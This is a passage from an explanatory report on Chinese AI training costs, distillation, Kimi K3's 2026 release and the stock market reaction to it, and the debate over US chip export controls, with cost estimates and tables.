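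The individual projects AsiaOne describes are modest. In November 2024, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had taken about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Such projects show that distillation is common, but not what it contributed to the leading Chinese models.

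Distillation's contribution probably differs between parts of training. V3's pretraining was cheap mainly because the model uses few of its parameters for each token. Training on a teacher's answers doesn't reduce the arithmetic per token, although better data can make each token more useful. DeepSeek's Qwen 32B experiment shows that distillation can be the most important part of post-training, at least for smaller models. Most of the exchanges Anthropic reported also concerned post-training skills, such as programming and tool use. The two people's account therefore fits the low pretraining costs better, while the US official could be right about some of the skills that customers notice most.

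### What a low cost signals when a teacher was involved

If a developer relied on distillation, its low training cost is good evidence that it can follow the leaders cheaply, but weaker evidence that it could have reached the same level first, without a stronger model's outputs to train on.

Chinese researchers have raised this problem themselves. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but said that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued in a White House memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies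 get better at detecting distillation. His argument applies more to future models than to existing ones, since a distilled model keeps what it has already learned.

Following the leading developers still takes a lot of skill and computing power. A teacher model's answers are useful only to a developer that already has a capable base model. Moonshot used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain K2, and any later distillation would not have reduced that figure. Reinforcement learning also needs a strong base model. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, a math benchmark. It succeeded only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

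DeepSeek also has evidence that its reinforcement learning doesn't depend on a reasoning teacher. It applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data couldn't have included that model's reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. A 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 scored much higher, 55.5%, although it started from a different Qwen model.

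## Kimi K3 and the stock market fall of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. Technology shares fell sharply in Asia the next day and then in the United States, and traders began talking about a "Kimi moment", a reference to DeepSeek's effect on the market in January 2025. Unlike DeepSeek, which had published a very low training cost, Moonshot gave no cost for K3.

### The release

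K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and can read up to a million tokens at once. Moonshot AI promised in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the weights by 27 July, and released them later that month.

K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59. The best earlier open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for another six months.

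Some reports made K3 sound stronger than its developer did. Gordon (2026) wrote in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Moonshot claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's announcement used those words about a single test, in which models tried to speed up low-level GPU code. Moonshot said that K3's overall performance trailed both rivals and that users would notice a gap. The size of the gap varied by task. K3 scored 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, against 53.3% for Fable 5, and The Decoder reports that British government testers found K3's cyber abilities far behind the frontier.

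Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, against $50 for Fable 5. Comparing these prices exaggerates the saving, because K3 uses many tokens to reach an answer. It wrote about 130 million on the index's tests, roughly twice the median for other models. Taboga therefore also compares the cost of running the whole index.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the index |
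|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's price per token was 70% lower than Fable 5's, but it cost only 57% less to run. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, its price per token was 50% lower, but it cost only 29% less to run. K3 cost more than three times as much to run as GLM-5.2 or Grok 4.5. R1 had been about 27 times cheaper per token than o1-preview, a far larger difference than any in this table.

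### Estimating the training cost

Moonshot's announcement contains no training cost, GPU-hours or token count, and neither do published summaries of its 47-page technical report. Moonshot had also given no official figure for K2 Thinking.

The technical report gives 104.2 billion as the number of active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Before the technical report came out, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* had estimated 50 billion. Multiplying K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters by 16/896, the share of experts it uses for each token, gives that number. The calculation misses the parameters that every token uses, including two large shared experts. A cost estimate made in launch week from the 50 billion figure would have been about half what it should have been.

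The number of training tokens has to be assumed. Moonshot trained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2*, and probably used at least as many for K3, which is larger. If it kept the same ratio of tokens to active parameters, about 475 to one, K3 would have needed about 50 trillion. The table shows the cost of pretraining alone across that range, in millions of dollars, using Epoch AI's conversion from operations to dollars and the H800's 16-bit speed.

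| Training tokens | Training compute | Low: 35% utilisation, $1.50 an hour | Middle: 25%, $2 | High: 15%, $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 12 | 22 | 54 |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 42 | 105 |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 38 | 70 | 176 |

A reasonable central estimate is therefore about $40 million, but anything from $12 million to $176 million is possible. The announcement doesn't identify the chips Moonshot used, and the range would be wider if they weren't the ones assumed here.

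Post-training could add a lot to the cost. Moonshot trained nine teacher models with reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into K3. It created 51.2 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which the model can run code, across training and evaluation. If reinforcement learning took a tenth as many operations as pretraining but ran at 5% utilisation, it would raise the middle estimate by half, to about $63 million.

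The estimate is rough, but K3 almost certainly cost more to train than K2. K3 would have needed as little compute as K2 only if Moonshot had trained it on fewer than 5 trillion tokens, less than a third of K2's total.

### The claim of 2.5 times better efficiency

Moonshot did make one claim about efficiency. It said that K3's design and training methods gave roughly a 2.5-fold improvement in "scaling efficiency" over K2. In other words:

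efficiency gain = compute needed with K2's methods ÷ compute needed with K3's methods, for an equally good model

According to a summary of the *Kimi K3* technical report, Moonshot derived the number from scaling curves, which plot how a model improves as its developer uses more compute. If the claim is right and K3 cost $42 million, training an equally good model with K2's methods would have cost about $105 million.

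Part of the gain comes from a technique called Attention Residuals. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the contribution of any one early layer fades as the model gets deeper. With Attention Residuals, each layer learns which earlier outputs to draw on. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at 1.25-fold. If the gains multiply, the other changes account for a factor of two. They include better training data, a sparser choice of experts and a form of attention that needs less computation. In three quarters of its attention layers, K3 keeps a fixed-size memory of the text instead of comparing each new token with every earlier one, which saves the most computation on long texts.

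A 2.5-fold gain is not unusual for the year between K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, and K3. Estimates of algorithmic progress across the field range from about threefold to sixfold a year. Outsiders can't confirm the 2.5-fold figure from the released weights, because they would have to train models with both sets of methods.

Moonshot used the gain to build a much better model, with three to ten times as much pretraining compute as K2, so K3 was not cheap to train.

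### The falls of 17 July

Reports of the fall cover different periods, and some give prices from the middle of the trading day. The table combines Taboga's closing prices with figures for 17 July from *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) and *China's Moonshot AI launched its largest model ever* (Tolomia, 2026).

| | Change on 17 July | Source for 17 July | Close of 15 July to close of 17 July (Taboga) |
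|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, chip manufacturer | −7% | Gordon | not given |
| SoftBank, OpenAI investor | −9.0% | Gordon | not given |
| Z.ai | down as much as 30% | Tolomia | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | down as much as 16% | Tolomia | −17.1% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.0% by 2 p.m. in New York | Gordon | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −1.2% by 2 p.m. in New York | Gordon | −4.6% |

In a later article, *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, the same journalist, Gordon (2026), says that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion. That doesn't fit the percentages, because a 4.6% fall would be worth $600 billion only if Nvidia had been worth about $13 trillion, more than twice its value that October. The figure may cover a longer period or be a mix-up with Nvidia's $593 billion loss in January 2025.

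Investors had been selling chip shares before K3 appeared, and there was other bad news. TNW's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* lists the war with Iran, worries about interest rates and inflation, and a 9% fall in Netflix shares after its results. It also cites disappointing results at TSMC, although TSMC had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. In South Korea and Japan, which both have large chip industries, the main share indexes fell by more than 6% and more than 4%.

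Shares in K3's closest competitors fell furthest. Z.ai had the best open-weight model until that week, when K3 beat it by six points on the Intelligence Index. An analyst at Bank of America wrote that K3 "raises the capability ceiling for China AI models" and put the burden of proof on other independent developers.

Z.ai's shares were also unusually vulnerable. They had risen more than 1,100% since the company's listing in January, and its market value had at times reached about $128 billion, roughly 1,200 times its revenue for the previous year. Even after losing 35%, the shares would have been worth more than seven times their listing price. Shares valued that highly can fall a long way on modest news, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much business investors expected Z.ai to lose to Moonshot.

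### Taboga's comparison with January 2025

In October 2026 Taboga compared the market's reactions to R1 and K3. The returns below run from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last day.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World semiconductor index | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
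| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but chip companies bore the losses in January 2025 and rival model developers' shares fell most in July 2026. Taboga's explanation is that R1 made investors doubt their forecasts of demand for computing, while they learned mainly from K3 that one more credible supplier was offering near-frontier models at roughly the existing price.

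Prices also moved sooner after K3's release than after R1's, reacting almost at once rather than after a week. Investors may have learned from January 2025 to watch Chinese releases, but the sell-off already under way would also have made the response look quick.

Taboga warns against reading any of these returns as the effect of a model release. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and the July window also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. The returns aren't upper limits on the damage either, because good news about a company could have offset part of it. Taboga also calls the window boundaries somewhat arbitrary.

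The comparison depends on where each window starts and ends. The January window runs from a Friday to a Monday and contains one day of trading, while the July window contains two, so an equal fall in the S&P 500 was about half as steep per day in July. The January window also opens four days after R1's release, just before prices fell. Starting a window just before a fall makes it more likely to show a large loss, whatever the cause.

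The contrast between the two episodes is stronger after a crude correction for the wider market. Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 in January 2025 but only 1.5 points more in July 2026, so a fear specific to Nvidia can explain little of its July fall.

The finding about Chinese rivals is less certain. Z.ai and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have lowered their share prices as much. Shares in the large Chinese companies that traded in both windows moved only a few percent each time.

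Taboga thinks those companies were protected by what they own besides their models. Customers usually buy a service, which needs servers, software, security guarantees and support as well as a model, and a developer that publishes its weights gives away only the model. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi can earn money from AI through their other businesses, while Z.ai and MiniMax depend much more on selling models. Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions within days of the launch because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

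That protection is limited. The share of OpenRouter tokens handled by the leading American developers' closed models fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July, although their total use nearly tripled. Alphabet and Meta also lost more than Nvidia in the July window. If K3 contributed to the falls, this suggests that investors saw some threat to American developers too.

### Cheap to train, cheap to buy or nearly as good

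Much of the commentary on K3 treated three different pieces of news as one. TNW wrote that markets sell whenever "China shows the frontier can be reached on the cheap", and Gordon described K3 as close to Fable 5 "at a fraction of the cost". The only cost either article gives for K3 is its selling price.

| News | Who has most reason to worry | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low training cost | Chipmakers, if developers then buy fewer chips | About $6 million, including V3 | None published |
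| Low selling price | Developers that charge more | About 27 times below o1-preview | Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 3.4 times GLM-5.2's |
| Narrow capability gap | Developers of similar models | Close to o1 on mathematics and science | Three points behind Fable 5 |

R1 combined a claim of cheap training, a low price and a narrow capability gap. K3 also had a narrow capability gap, but its price was not as low, and its 2.5-fold efficiency claim was at most a hint of cheap training. The heavy losses at Z.ai and MiniMax fit the narrow capability gap best. A low price would explain them less well, since Z.ai was already selling GLM-5.2 for less than a third of K3's price.

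Any investors who sold chip shares because they thought K3 was cheap to train had no cost figure to base that on. Moonshot apparently used several times as much compute for K3 as for its previous model, which is, if anything, good news for chip companies.

### Why price is a poor guide to training cost

The price of a token has to cover the cost of producing it, and whatever is left goes towards research, training and profit:

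price = serving cost + contribution to research and training + profit or loss

Training is a fixed cost, so the training cost per token depends on how many tokens the developer sells. If K3 cost $42 million to train, that comes to $4.20 per million output tokens if Moonshot sells 10 trillion of them, or 42 cents if it sells 100 trillion. Once the money is spent, the developer can charge whatever customers will pay. TNW reports that DeepSeek had just cut its prices by 75%, which did not change what it had already spent on training.

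Serving costs don't explain the price differences between models either. K3 uses 104.2 billion parameters for each token and DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion, so K3 needs about twice as much arithmetic, but its output is priced 17 times as high. Memory and networking may account for some of the difference, but much of it is probably a pricing decision. Moonshot set K3's price close to that of Anthropic's mid-range models, while other Chinese developers accept thin margins, or none, to win customers. Investors can fund those low prices for some time. Moonshot itself raised $2 billion in May 2026.

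When a model's weights are open, companies that had no part in training it can sell access to it. These hosts pay only for "GPUs and energy", as the founder of one AI measurement company told Gordon, while Anthropic's prices also have to support its research. Competition between hosts should therefore push the price of an open model towards the cost of serving it, however much the developer spent on training.

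By 30 July, no host on OpenRouter charged less than Moonshot for K3, according to Chen and colleagues. The model is hard to serve, since it doesn't fit on a single server of Nvidia's B200 chips and Moonshot recommends using 64 or more chips together. Hosts also had little reason to undercut Moonshot while it was turning customers away. An analyst argues in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets a Chinese developer with few chips use capacity that other companies have built.

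Government support may also lower prices. Taboga describes state-backed investment funds, public spending on computing centres, and vouchers that reduce what Chinese companies pay for computing power, data and access to models. But Taboga cautions against treating a low price or a low reported training cost as evidence of subsidy, because the effects of public support can't be separated from those of good engineering or commercial strategy with the available information. Cheaper electricity and domestic chips also lower costs in China.

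### The milder response to DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, three months before K3. V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, runs on Huawei's processors and costs $0.87 per million output tokens. Gordon writes that it "didn't shock markets quite as much as its predecessor", but gives no share prices, so the evidence for a milder response is weak.

If a low price were enough to cause a sell-off, V4 should have had a larger effect than K3. V4 also gave investors a more direct reason to worry about Nvidia, since a strong model that runs on Huawei chips could reduce Chinese demand for American chips.

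Investors may have been better prepared for V4. It was a long-awaited update from a company already known for low prices, and investors had by then seen cloud companies keep spending for more than a year after R1. K3 came closer to the frontier than they expected and arrived when chip shares were already falling. Either could explain why investors reacted more strongly to K3, but comparing two releases can't show which mattered more.

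## Cheap training and the dispute over chip export controls

The United States introduced broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 to slow Chinese progress in AI. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model with a stated training cost of $5.6 million, therefore looked to some people like proof that the controls had failed. Others concluded from the same figure that the US should restrict more chips.

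### Why the H800 matters

The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if its calculating speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips both exceeded set limits. Nvidia made the H800 for China by slowing the H100's links to other chips and leaving its calculating speed unchanged. The US extended the ban to the H800 in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s in late 2024, and Amodei thinks Nvidia probably shipped them before the ban.

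V3 is therefore a weak test of what a developer can do without advanced chips. DeepSeek probably bought its chips legally, and its engineers partly worked around the slow links between them.

The other chips DeepSeek reportedly had are more contentious. The US has never allowed H100 sales to China, so Amodei infers that any H100s DeepSeek owned were smuggled. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls. The H20 was still legal to sell to China in January 2025. It is worse for training than the H100, but Patel and colleagues note that it has more and faster memory, which makes it efficient at generating answers.

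### The argument that the controls failed or backfired

*DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reports that critics of the controls were already citing DeepSeek as evidence against them when Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, made the strongest version of the argument in the Financial Times, writing that Chinese gains in efficiency were a direct response to the restrictions and that "the US has inadvertently spurred its innovation". If she is right, tighter controls could backfire by pushing America's rivals to need fewer chips.

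Part of V3's design fits this account. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers because data moved slowly between chips, and the 2022 rules had made Nvidia slow some of those links. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also seems to believe that companies learn to cut costs when resources are scarce. In a 2026 meeting with investors, he reportedly said that American companies don't develop this skill because they don't have to. The remark comes from Momentum Asia's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an unofficial translation of a recording that Liang has not confirmed.

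Other savings have less to do with the controls. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that compressed attention began when a young researcher reviewed how attention designs had evolved and thought of an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. Sparse experts save money for any developer, with or without a chip shortage. V3's cost was roughly on the existing trend, so the controls may have little unusual efficiency to explain. Amodei argues that DeepSeek wasn't much more short of resources than American companies, and that the controls were not the main reason it innovated.

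Whether the controls failed also depends on their purpose. They had failed by January 2025 if they were meant to stop every Chinese company from training a competitive model. But if the aim was to keep China from assembling millions of chips, a training run on 2,048 chips is little evidence either way.

### The argument that the controls work with a delay

Patel and colleagues say the lag in the controls was the key to DeepSeek getting such a large cluster. A ban stops new sales, but the chips a developer already owns stay usable for years. High-Flyer bought its A100s before any restrictions, and Chinese companies had a year to buy H800s. Nvidia also produced more than a million H20s in the nine months before February 2025. On this view, V3's cost reflects the gaps in the 2022 rules and is weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed.

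The controls should then hurt more as American companies move to chips that Chinese companies can't buy. The hardware list in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) implies that a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a peak 16-bit speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. That is 2.3 times the H800's speed, so about 900 GB200s could match the cluster that trained V3. Amodei predicted in January 2025 that export controls would greatly widen the gap between American and Chinese clusters in the next generation.

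Unless proponents of this argument give a date, they can use it to explain away any Chinese success. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a full 33 months after the US banned the H800. If Moonshot trained K3 only on chips sold before that ban, the delay has been very long. If it used newer chips, the question is whether they were legal ones like the H20 or banned ones that got past the export controls.

### The argument that efficiency makes chips more valuable

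Amodei thinks cheap training strengthens the case for controls. To explain why, he imagines that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million solves 40%, and one costing $100 million solves 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, a developer can reach 40% for $5 million. But better models are so valuable that developers usually keep spending and train a stronger one.

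He expected AI that outperforms almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He argued that smugglers might supply tens of thousands of chips, but that $100 billion of trade is much harder to hide than $1 billion. Well-enforced controls could therefore determine whether China had such systems at the same time as the US.

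Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had already worked out a general version of this argument. They distinguish two effects of falling costs:

- The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level for the same money.

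When training becomes more efficient, followers can reach capabilities the leaders already had, while the leaders use the same improvements to develop new ones. As long as both have the improvements, the developers that invest most in compute tend to discover new capabilities first.

Amodei's numbers show both effects. If efficiency doubles, the $10 million developer goes from 40% to about 46%, and the $100 million developer from 60% to about 66%. The follower is closer to the leader's old score, but the gap between them is still 20 points.

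So efficiency alone does not widen the leader's advantage. Amodei's claim that controls now matter more also depends on the premise that the same gap matters more at a higher level of capability. He supports this premise by arguing that AI systems may eventually help build better ones, allowing a country to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

According to Pilz and colleagues, the leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, because there is little left to gain once a model solves almost every problem. It also shrinks when leaders publish a model's weights or when followers distill a leader's model without permission. The advantage grows if leaders increase their spending faster than others or keep their best methods secret.

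Fast progress also shortens the time a chip advantage buys. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower. The follower can match the leader's current model once the compute needed to train it has fallen tenfold:

lead in years = log(compute advantage) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

The table uses Amodei's fourfold yearly fall, the sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues, and the 16-fold median for followers from the MIRI study. It assumes that each side's compute stays the same and that the follower can use every improvement.

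| Leader's compute advantage | 4-fold yearly fall | 6-fold | 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 30 times | 29 months | 23 months | 15 months |

On these assumptions, controls that preserved a tenfold advantage would delay China's access to a given capability by roughly one to two years. People who expect AI to transform military power or AI research within that time will consider this a long delay, while those who expect slower change may not think it worth the lost chip sales.

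### The argument that the shortage affects research and service

Miles Brundage, an AI policy expert who had recently left OpenAI, argued on a podcast in January 2025 that more chips would still help even if DeepSeek had trained a powerful model on few of them. Kahn quotes his examples, which include running more experiments, generating more answers to the same question, and building groups of agents that correct one another. American companies had more chips, so they were better placed to do all this.

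The cost of a final run excludes these uses, which together usually need far more compute than the run. A developer could therefore complete a run like V3's and still be badly short of chips.

Five months before V3, Liang gave the most direct testimony about the shortage. Asked about raising money, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In the same interview he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones, with one doubling due to weaker model designs and training methods and another due to less efficient use of data.

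His statement strongly suggests that the controls had some effect. It is also compatible with Zhang's argument, since a chip shortage could have forced DeepSeek to economise. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek needed the missing chips for experiments, larger models or customers.

Evidence from 2026, such as Moonshot's pause in new subscriptions after K3's launch, supports the claim about service better than the one about research. Liang reportedly told investors that exploratory research needs few chips and that DeepSeek lagged in post-training mainly because it lacked high-quality labelled data. He reportedly added that time was more of a bottleneck there than money or chips. But he was trying to reassure investors, so he had a reason to play down the chip shortage.

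### What would settle the dispute

A cheap final run is consistent with all these arguments. They differ more clearly in what they predict about chips and capabilities.

| Argument | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls failed or backfired | Chinese developers stay close to the frontier without banned chips | Their best models turn out to depend on banned chips |
| The controls work with a delay | The capability gap widens as China's older chips fall behind | The gap keeps narrowing although few new advanced chips arrive |
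| Efficiency makes chips more valuable | Developers with the most compute reach new capabilities first | A developer with far less compute gets there first |
| The shortage affects research and service | Chinese developers train good models but have to ration experiments and customers | They have plenty of chips to spare |

Testing these predictions requires knowing which chips Chinese developers have, how they obtained them and what they use them for. Companies rarely publish any of this.

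### Which chips Chinese developers have

When Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation in July 2026, he also accused it of breaking export controls to build K3. He said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, but *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagrees with the accusation.

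If Kratsios is right, K3 is evidence of weak enforcement, and it can't show what a Chinese developer could achieve under effective controls. But he wrote "likely", and his post does not establish how much of K3's training ran on those chips.

DeepSeek may also have access to restricted hardware. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses leaked minutes of Liang's investor meeting, in which he reportedly said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Larger internet companies received more, but Liang said they also needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The minutes don't specify how many chips he meant or how DeepSeek would obtain them. If the minutes are accurate, they weaken any claim that DeepSeek's recent models show what is possible under the controls.

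### How the capability gap has changed

In January 2025 Amodei judged V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older. R1 came only about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though Patel and colleagues attribute this to reasoning training being new, which made large gains cheap. By July 2026, K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. The gap on general benchmarks therefore did not widen, contrary to what the delay argument predicts, though banned chips and distillation may have helped to close it.

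The gap is much larger on some of the hardest tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3's hacking ability a week after its launch. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities exploited to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
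| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

K3 was still the strongest open-weight model tested. It scored 32% on the exploit benchmark overall, against 24% for the previous best. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would see a smaller difference.

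These results fit the pattern Pilz and colleagues describe, in which followers catch up on established tasks while leaders keep an advantage on new ones. The results don't show that chips caused the advantage, because American developers also have more experience and more high-quality data. Nobody knows how close K3 would have come if Moonshot could have bought any chip it wanted.

### Meituan's training run on Chinese chips

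In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, released LongCat-2.0, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan trained the model on a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that this would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began in October 2022.

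The model's official description, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion training tokens. The usual rule puts pretraining at about:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

That is three times the compute used to pretrain V3. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model during training, so the chips were evidently reliable enough for a long run.

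But they were probably much slower than Nvidia's. Meituan reports using "millions of accelerator-days" (an accelerator is an AI chip). If that means two million, each chip averaged about 5.8 × 10^13 operations per second, roughly a sixth of what DeepSeek got from an H800. At DeepSeek's speed, the same pretraining would have taken about 340,000 chip-days. The difference would be larger if "millions" means five million, but it may be smaller because the formula leaves out some arithmetic, especially for very long texts.

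Slow chips don't necessarily make training expensive. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that a Chinese company can buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. At that ratio, six local chips cost 40% less than one Nvidia chip, not counting electricity, networking and extra engineering. Making enough of them may be the harder problem. Huawei's 384-chip system has a peak speed 42% higher than Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but it uses more than five times as many chips.

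Using them also takes a lot of software work. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how researchers post-trained DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's 384-chip systems. To speed up training, they rewrote low-level code and built an AI agent to help optimise it.

In Meituan's own comparison, LongCat-2.0 was competitive with American models but behind the best. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, against 58.6 for GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, it scored below all five American models in the comparison.

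LongCat-2.0 is the best evidence here that Chinese developers can train large models without Nvidia chips, and it weakens any argument for export controls that assumes they can't. It doesn't show that Chinese chips are plentiful. Meituan doesn't name the manufacturer, so outsiders can't tell whether the chips contain foreign-made parts, such as memory.

### US decisions on chip sales, 2025–2026

When DeepSeek released R1, American companies could sell China the H20 but not the H100 or H800. Amodei called for a ban on the H20 in the essay where he discussed V3's cost. The US government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December it also allowed sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

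| Date | Decision | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Halt H20 sales | The chips could end up in Chinese supercomputers |
| July 2025 | Allow H20 sales again | Trade talks, and keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
| December 2025 | Allow H200 sales to approved customers | American jobs, manufacturing and tax revenue |

Cheap training is not among these reasons. The link between DeepSeek and the April ban is commentators' inference from the timing, though DeepSeek may have influenced officials without their saying so. The US advisory of September 2026 disputed the $5.6 million figure, but it was about distillation, not chip sales.

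The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on export licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records, which the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to export. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 were for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba.

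That is more than 17 times SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's chips, and close to the scale that Amodei thought controls had to prevent. But few of the chips seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the bureau approved the licences between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

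The US response to K3 focused more on illicit access and Chinese models than on licensed chip sales. In May, the government had already reaffirmed in a memo its ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, and officials were examining whether some of these companies had obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. After K3's release, Kratsios cited banned chips and distillation, not a low training cost.

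K3 also revived efforts within the administration to restrict the use of Chinese open models in the US, according to an Axios report cited by the Chinese state-run Global Times (Zhang 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap to use and nearly as good as American ones. A ban would be separate from chip controls and would depend little on what Moonshot spent on training.

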